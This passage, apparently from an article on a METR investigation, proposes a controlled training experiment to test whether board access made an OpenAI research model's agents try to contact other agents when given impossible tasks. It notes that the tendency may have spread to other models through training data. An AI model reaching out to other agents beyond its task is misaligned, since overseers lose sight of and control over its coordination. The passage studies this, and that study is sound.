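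To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI could train two copies of the same early version of the model, one with access to a board and one without, then give both the same impossible tasks in fresh environments containing no messages. If 15 per cent of agents trained with the board tried to contact others, compared with 5 per cent of those trained without it, about 140 runs of each would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Comparing versions saved before and after May would be cheaper but less conclusive, because they would also differ in everything else the model had learned in between.

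Outside researchers cannot run either test because OpenAI has deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the research model had generated training data for other models. Such data could have passed the tendency on to models that never had access to a board.
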